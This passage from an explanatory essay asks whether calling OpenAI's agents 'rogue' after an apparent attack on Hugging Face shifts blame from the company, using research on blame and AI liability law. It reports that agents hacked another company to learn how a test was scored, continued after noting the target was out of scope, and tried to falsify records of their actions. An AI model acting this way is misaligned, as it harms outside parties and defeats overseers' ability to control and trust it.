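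Matthias thought the gap would force society to choose between giving up such machines and accepting that nobody would answer for some of the harm they do. He did not offer it as an excuse for companies. Someone who believes OpenAI couldn't have predicted its agents' behaviour therefore has a reason to say OpenAI shouldn't have been running them.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different mistake, which is to blame a person for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. She called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

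Salvaggio and Khlaaf fear the reverse, that blaming the machine will protect people. But OpenAI's technical report may also create a crumple zone of the kind Elish describes. It attributes the advice to let the tests continue on 27 June to "on-call response staff", and says that in early July the significance of the agents' messages was "not apparent to leaders". Readers could therefore blame the people who happened to be on call. Those staff had some control, since they could have advised stopping the tests, but nothing in the report suggests that they had trained the model, designed the shared package service or decided which tests OpenAI would monitor. Salvaggio avoids this mistake by blaming OpenAI's decisions as a company rather than any employee.

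Khlaaf's charge is closest to what the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call "agency laundering". *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019) defines it as obscuring one's moral responsibility by having a technology take some action and letting it keep others from demanding an account of the results. One of the paper's examples is the use of algorithms to evaluate schoolteachers. A school district can defend dismissing a teacher by pointing to the teacher's score, even if nobody can explain how the software produced it.

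OpenAI's conduct only partly fits this definition. The school district wants its software to make decisions about teachers, while OpenAI did not want its agents to attack anyone. OpenAI also published a long account that includes several of its own failures, which companies trying to avoid explaining themselves don't usually do. But the account doesn't say why OpenAI employees let the tests continue, and focusing on what the agents did can make that omission harder to notice.

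The definition treats laundering as something a company does with its own responsibility, so it matters whether OpenAI encouraged the "rogue" story. A newspaper that writes "rogue" on its own initiative may give readers a misleading impression, but OpenAI has laundered its responsibility only if it helped create that impression or took advantage of it.

### What experiments show about wording and blame

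Small changes in wording can change how much people blame someone. In *Subtle Linguistic Cues Influence Perceived Blame and Financial Liability* (2010), the psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky gave people one of two accounts of a restaurant fire that caused $1,500 of damage. The accounts described the same events, but in one a diner "toppled the candle", while in the other the candle toppled. People who read the first version blamed the diner more and said she should pay about $935 on average, 36% more than the average of about $689 among those who read the second.

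They found a similar effect for an event already familiar to many people, the 2004 Super Bowl half-time show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Some participants read that he "ripped the costume" and others that "the costume ripped". The first group wanted him to pay 53% more, even though everyone in that comparison had also watched the video.

This experiment applies best to sentences that name no actor. It suggests that readers will blame OpenAI less after reading "hacking tests resumed" than after "OpenAI restarted its hacking tests". It applies less well to "OpenAI's agents went rogue", which names the agents as the actor and says whose they were. Readers might also blame the agents instead of OpenAI, whereas readers in the experiment could not sensibly blame the candle in the restaurant.

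Ziv Epstein, Sydney Levine, David Rand and Iyad Rahwan studied that kind of rivalry in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020). They started from a portrait made with AI that sold at Christie's for $432,000. They described an AI system to some participants as a tool an artist used and to others as an agent that created the art. They then asked how responsible each person involved was, including the artist and the technologist who developed the system.

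People held the artist less responsible when the AI was described as an agent, which supports Salvaggio, but they held the technologist more responsible. If an AI seems to act for itself, people may care less about who used it and more about who built it. OpenAI both trained the models and ran the test, so the two effects could cancel out, and the experiment does not show which would be stronger. It was also about art, and people may judge a hack differently.

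In *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (2024), the psychologist Minjoo Joo used scenarios based on real cases in which AI systems had done something wrong. People blamed the AI more when she made it seem more human by giving it details such as a name, an age and a hobby. They also put less blame on the company when they had to divide the blame among everyone involved, but not when they rated each party separately.

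This difference is crucial to Salvaggio's argument. Suppose readers would give OpenAI 8 out of 10 for blame whatever the headline, and the word "rogue" raises the AI's score from 2 to 6. OpenAI's share of the total falls from 80% to 57%, even though readers blame the company as much as before. The smaller share would matter if blame were a fixed total to be divided, as when two defendants split damages. But a model can't pay damages, so OpenAI would probably still have to pay its agents' part.

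More recent work on AI incidents deals with causes more than wording. In *Who Is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), Hilda Hadan and colleagues classified 202 incidents involving privacy or ethics. They found that poor decisions by organisations were a widespread cause, which supports Salvaggio's advice to ask about human decisions. They also found that developers rarely disclosed incidents themselves, so the public often learns about them from other people, whose wording the developer doesn't control.

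None of these experiments used a headline about a hack, but a direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give people the same article under one of three headlines: "OpenAI's agents go rogue", "OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face" or "OpenAI loses control of its agents". They could then ask readers to rate each party's blame on a separate scale and say what fine OpenAI should pay. To support Salvaggio, the first headline would have to lower OpenAI's own blame score or its fine. A long article might weaken any effect, because readers who continued past the headline would learn that OpenAI had turned off its filters.

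### Did people who said "rogue" go easy on OpenAI?

Officials who used the word "rogue" still criticized OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026), in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, announced a subpoena on 24 August over the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". In the same announcement, Attorney General Steve Marshall spoke of the threats "rogue AI" poses to companies and consumers. He also called the attack an "AI lab leak", which suggests that people failed to contain something dangerous.

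Marshall's office had already joined a coalition of 15 states that wrote to OpenAI at the start of August. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, said that OpenAI had "unleashed" an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight". "Unleashed" is close to Salvaggio's own "off leash", and its subject is OpenAI. Alabama's announcement, which contains almost the same sentence, said the coalition demanded that OpenAI stop all the tests that had led to the hack until it could show that it could run them safely. The coalition also told OpenAI to keep its records. Mack (2026) noted in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* that all 15 attorneys general were Republicans.

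Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, is a more mixed case. In Frazier, Salib and Patja (2026), *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, he speaks of "rogue agents" and says the AIs were "freaking out" over their impossible tasks. He thinks the main lesson is that the AIs themselves "are not under control". He also speaks fairly kindly of OpenAI's staff, describing them as smart people who really didn't want their models to attack anyone. A critic could take this as evidence that calling the agents rogue makes people more forgiving of OpenAI.

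But Salib wants much stricter rules for companies like OpenAI. He supports more mandatory reporting and more funding for investigators, and he finds it plausible that independent outsiders should monitor AI companies continuously, even without their consent. At one point, he also makes OpenAI look worse than the record does. He says OpenAI learned of the attack when Hugging Face told the company that its agents were responsible. OpenAI says its own staff made the connection and told Hugging Face.

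Salib wants more than ordinary safety rules because he doubts that better investigations would be enough. Investigators of an aeroplane crash don't have to worry that the aeroplane was trying to cheat on its safety tests, but the July agents tried to falsify the records of what they had done. His belief that the agents pursued goals of their own leads him to demand more of their maker.

*…but have the weights left the server?* goes further, stating that OpenAI's AI "went rogue and escaped". It calls on OpenAI to show that the model hadn't copied itself to someone else's computer, and says companies should have to show this after every escape. It adds that because AI companies can't prove their systems safe to the standard of other dangerous industries, they "shouldn't be building these AI systems at all". The Foundation for American Innovation later noted that the model's weights had stayed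 on OpenAI's computers, which answers the article's main worry but doesn't soften its criticism of OpenAI.

The word "rogue" also appears in reports of a lawsuit against OpenAI. Law360, in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, said the claim concerned "rogue AI agents that OpenAI knew were running amok". Here the word is part of the accusation against OpenAI, because a company that knows its agents are out of control has a duty to act. OpenAI, which has the most to gain from leniency, left the word out of its reports and conceded that early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

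These cases show that people can easily call the agents rogue and still blame OpenAI. They can't prove that the word has no effect, because attorneys general and campaigners have reasons to be harsh whatever they call the AI, and people who weren't bothered by the attack were less likely to write about it. Salvaggio's claim may still be true of readers who saw only a headline.

The framing may affect people's choice of remedies more than how much they blame OpenAI. Khlaaf wants companies to get basic engineering right, which includes network design and staff who are accountable for it. Salib also wants outsiders to monitor the models, because he expects the models to keep trying to cheat. The two remedies are compatible, but money and attention are limited, and a regulator who thinks only about rogue machines could neglect a badly designed package service.

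### Does liability depend on what the AI intended?

American law mostly doesn't require anyone to prove what an AI intended. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law on acting on someone else's behalf, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions in a way that nobody anticipated, its user faces the same legal consequences as with any other faulty instrument.

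The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin reached a similar conclusion in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). They argued that courts should judge the people and companies behind AI systems by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care, because the systems themselves may have no intentions for a court to find. What a claimant has to show depends on the kind of claim:

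| Kind of claim | What the claimant has to show about OpenAI | Does the AI's intent matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It took less care than a reasonable company would have, and this caused the harm. | No, though the agents' earlier behaviour may show that the harm was foreseeable. |
| Strict liability | It caused a kind of harm for which the law makes it pay even if it was careful. | No |
| Consumer protection | It treated consumers unfairly or deceptively. | No |
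| California's computer crime law | It "knowingly" got into someone else's computers without permission, or caused this to happen. | Possibly, if a court treats what the agents "knew" as OpenAI's knowledge. |

Dog owners in California are generally strictly liable for bites, meaning they have to pay even if they had no reason to expect the dog to bite. No such rule clearly covers AI agents, so someone suing over a hack usually has to show fault or find a statute that fits. Ordinary negligence claims against a stranger are also difficult when the victim has lost only money, and most of Hugging Face's known losses are financial.

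On 29 September, a New York nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack, and that this gives it the right to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets claimants challenge business practices that break other laws. Private claimants can't get damages under that law, and LASST isn't asking for any. It wants the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission.

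LASST's complaint cites a California law, in force since 1 January, that rules out the "rogue" defence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The same law still lets defendants argue that they did not cause the harm, that it wasn't foreseeable, or that somebody else was partly at fault. OpenAI could argue that nobody would have predicted that its agents would attack another company to learn how a test was scored. It could also point to the weaknesses in Hugging Face's own servers. So the legal case may depend on foreseeability, as Salvaggio's moral case does. OpenAI has called the suit "completely without merit".

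LASST also has to address the word "knowingly". OpenAI says it detected the July activity only after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. The June alert to OpenAI staff was about agents moving through the company's own network, not Hugging Face's.

Some of the agents, however, wrote that Hugging Face was outside their scope and continued anyway. If they had been employees, a court might well have treated their knowledge as the company's. Courts would have to extend that rule to AI agents, but the *Restatement* treats programs as instruments, and an instrument doesn't know anything. On this point, the critics' view that the agents are mere machinery could help OpenAI. LASST could avoid the problem by relying on what OpenAI's staff knew.

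### Investigations and reporting duties

State officials have more power than LASST to make OpenAI produce evidence. The subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) is addressed to OpenAI's companies and extends to their employees, officers, board members and "agents", which in this legal sense usually means people who act for a company. Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection laws, including its Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

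At the start of October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, revealed that he had also subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into the security risks of its models (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*). Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware then opened an investigation. Delaware had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier, and KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, notes that the restructuring was tied to an agreement with Bonta. Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, are Democrats, so the pressure on OpenAI has come from both parties. These investigations do not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

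OpenAI may have had fewer obligations under incident-reporting laws, but because of the definitions in the statutes, not because of headlines. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Salib, said that state laws usually require companies to report an incident only if it threatens human life or does a certain amount of financial damage. He credited a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI with noticing that the July attack probably wouldn't qualify, even though the legislators probably thought they had covered such cases.

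Europe has a similar problem, which a better word than "rogue" would not have fixed. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, frontier developers' duty to report serious incidents depends on one definition whose scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report the attack on RubyGems in May, and it has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

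### Proposed laws

Several proposals would make it easier to hold developers liable without asking what an AI intended. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for states. Under the bill, victims of a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would not have to prove negligence, a defect or "absence of human control". The institute says this would give developers a strong incentive to make models safe before release. The bill covers only catastrophic harm, so it probably wouldn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face.

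U.S. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Third parties include people like Hugging Face's staff, who never agreed to be part of OpenAI's test. A 2025 bill published by the Senate Judiciary Committee would treat AI systems as products, so a claim could rest on a faulty design. The bill counts a developer that uses a system for its own commercial purposes as a "deployer", which matters because the model behind most of the July attack was never for sale.

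SB 3444, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would by contrast shield developers from liability for disasters such as 100 deaths or a billion dollars in property damage, provided they published safety reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. WIRED reported that OpenAI backed the bill. The relevant intent is the company's, not the model's. A developer could truthfully say that it never wanted its model to do any harm, and the dispute would then be about whether it had been reckless.

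Lawsuits also come too late to prevent the first accident. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that relying on liability alone would be inadequate and even "in certain respects perverse", because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks. He wants the government or credible outside experts to check developers' work in advance. In September, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were discussing a similar measure that would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

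The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described it in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. As of early December it was not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start even if Congress passed it.

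Under that draft, a developer would gain nothing by saying it never meant its model to attack anyone, because liability would cover exactly those cases. If "rogue" means doing something the developer did not intend, evidence that an agent went rogue would help the victim's case against the developer.
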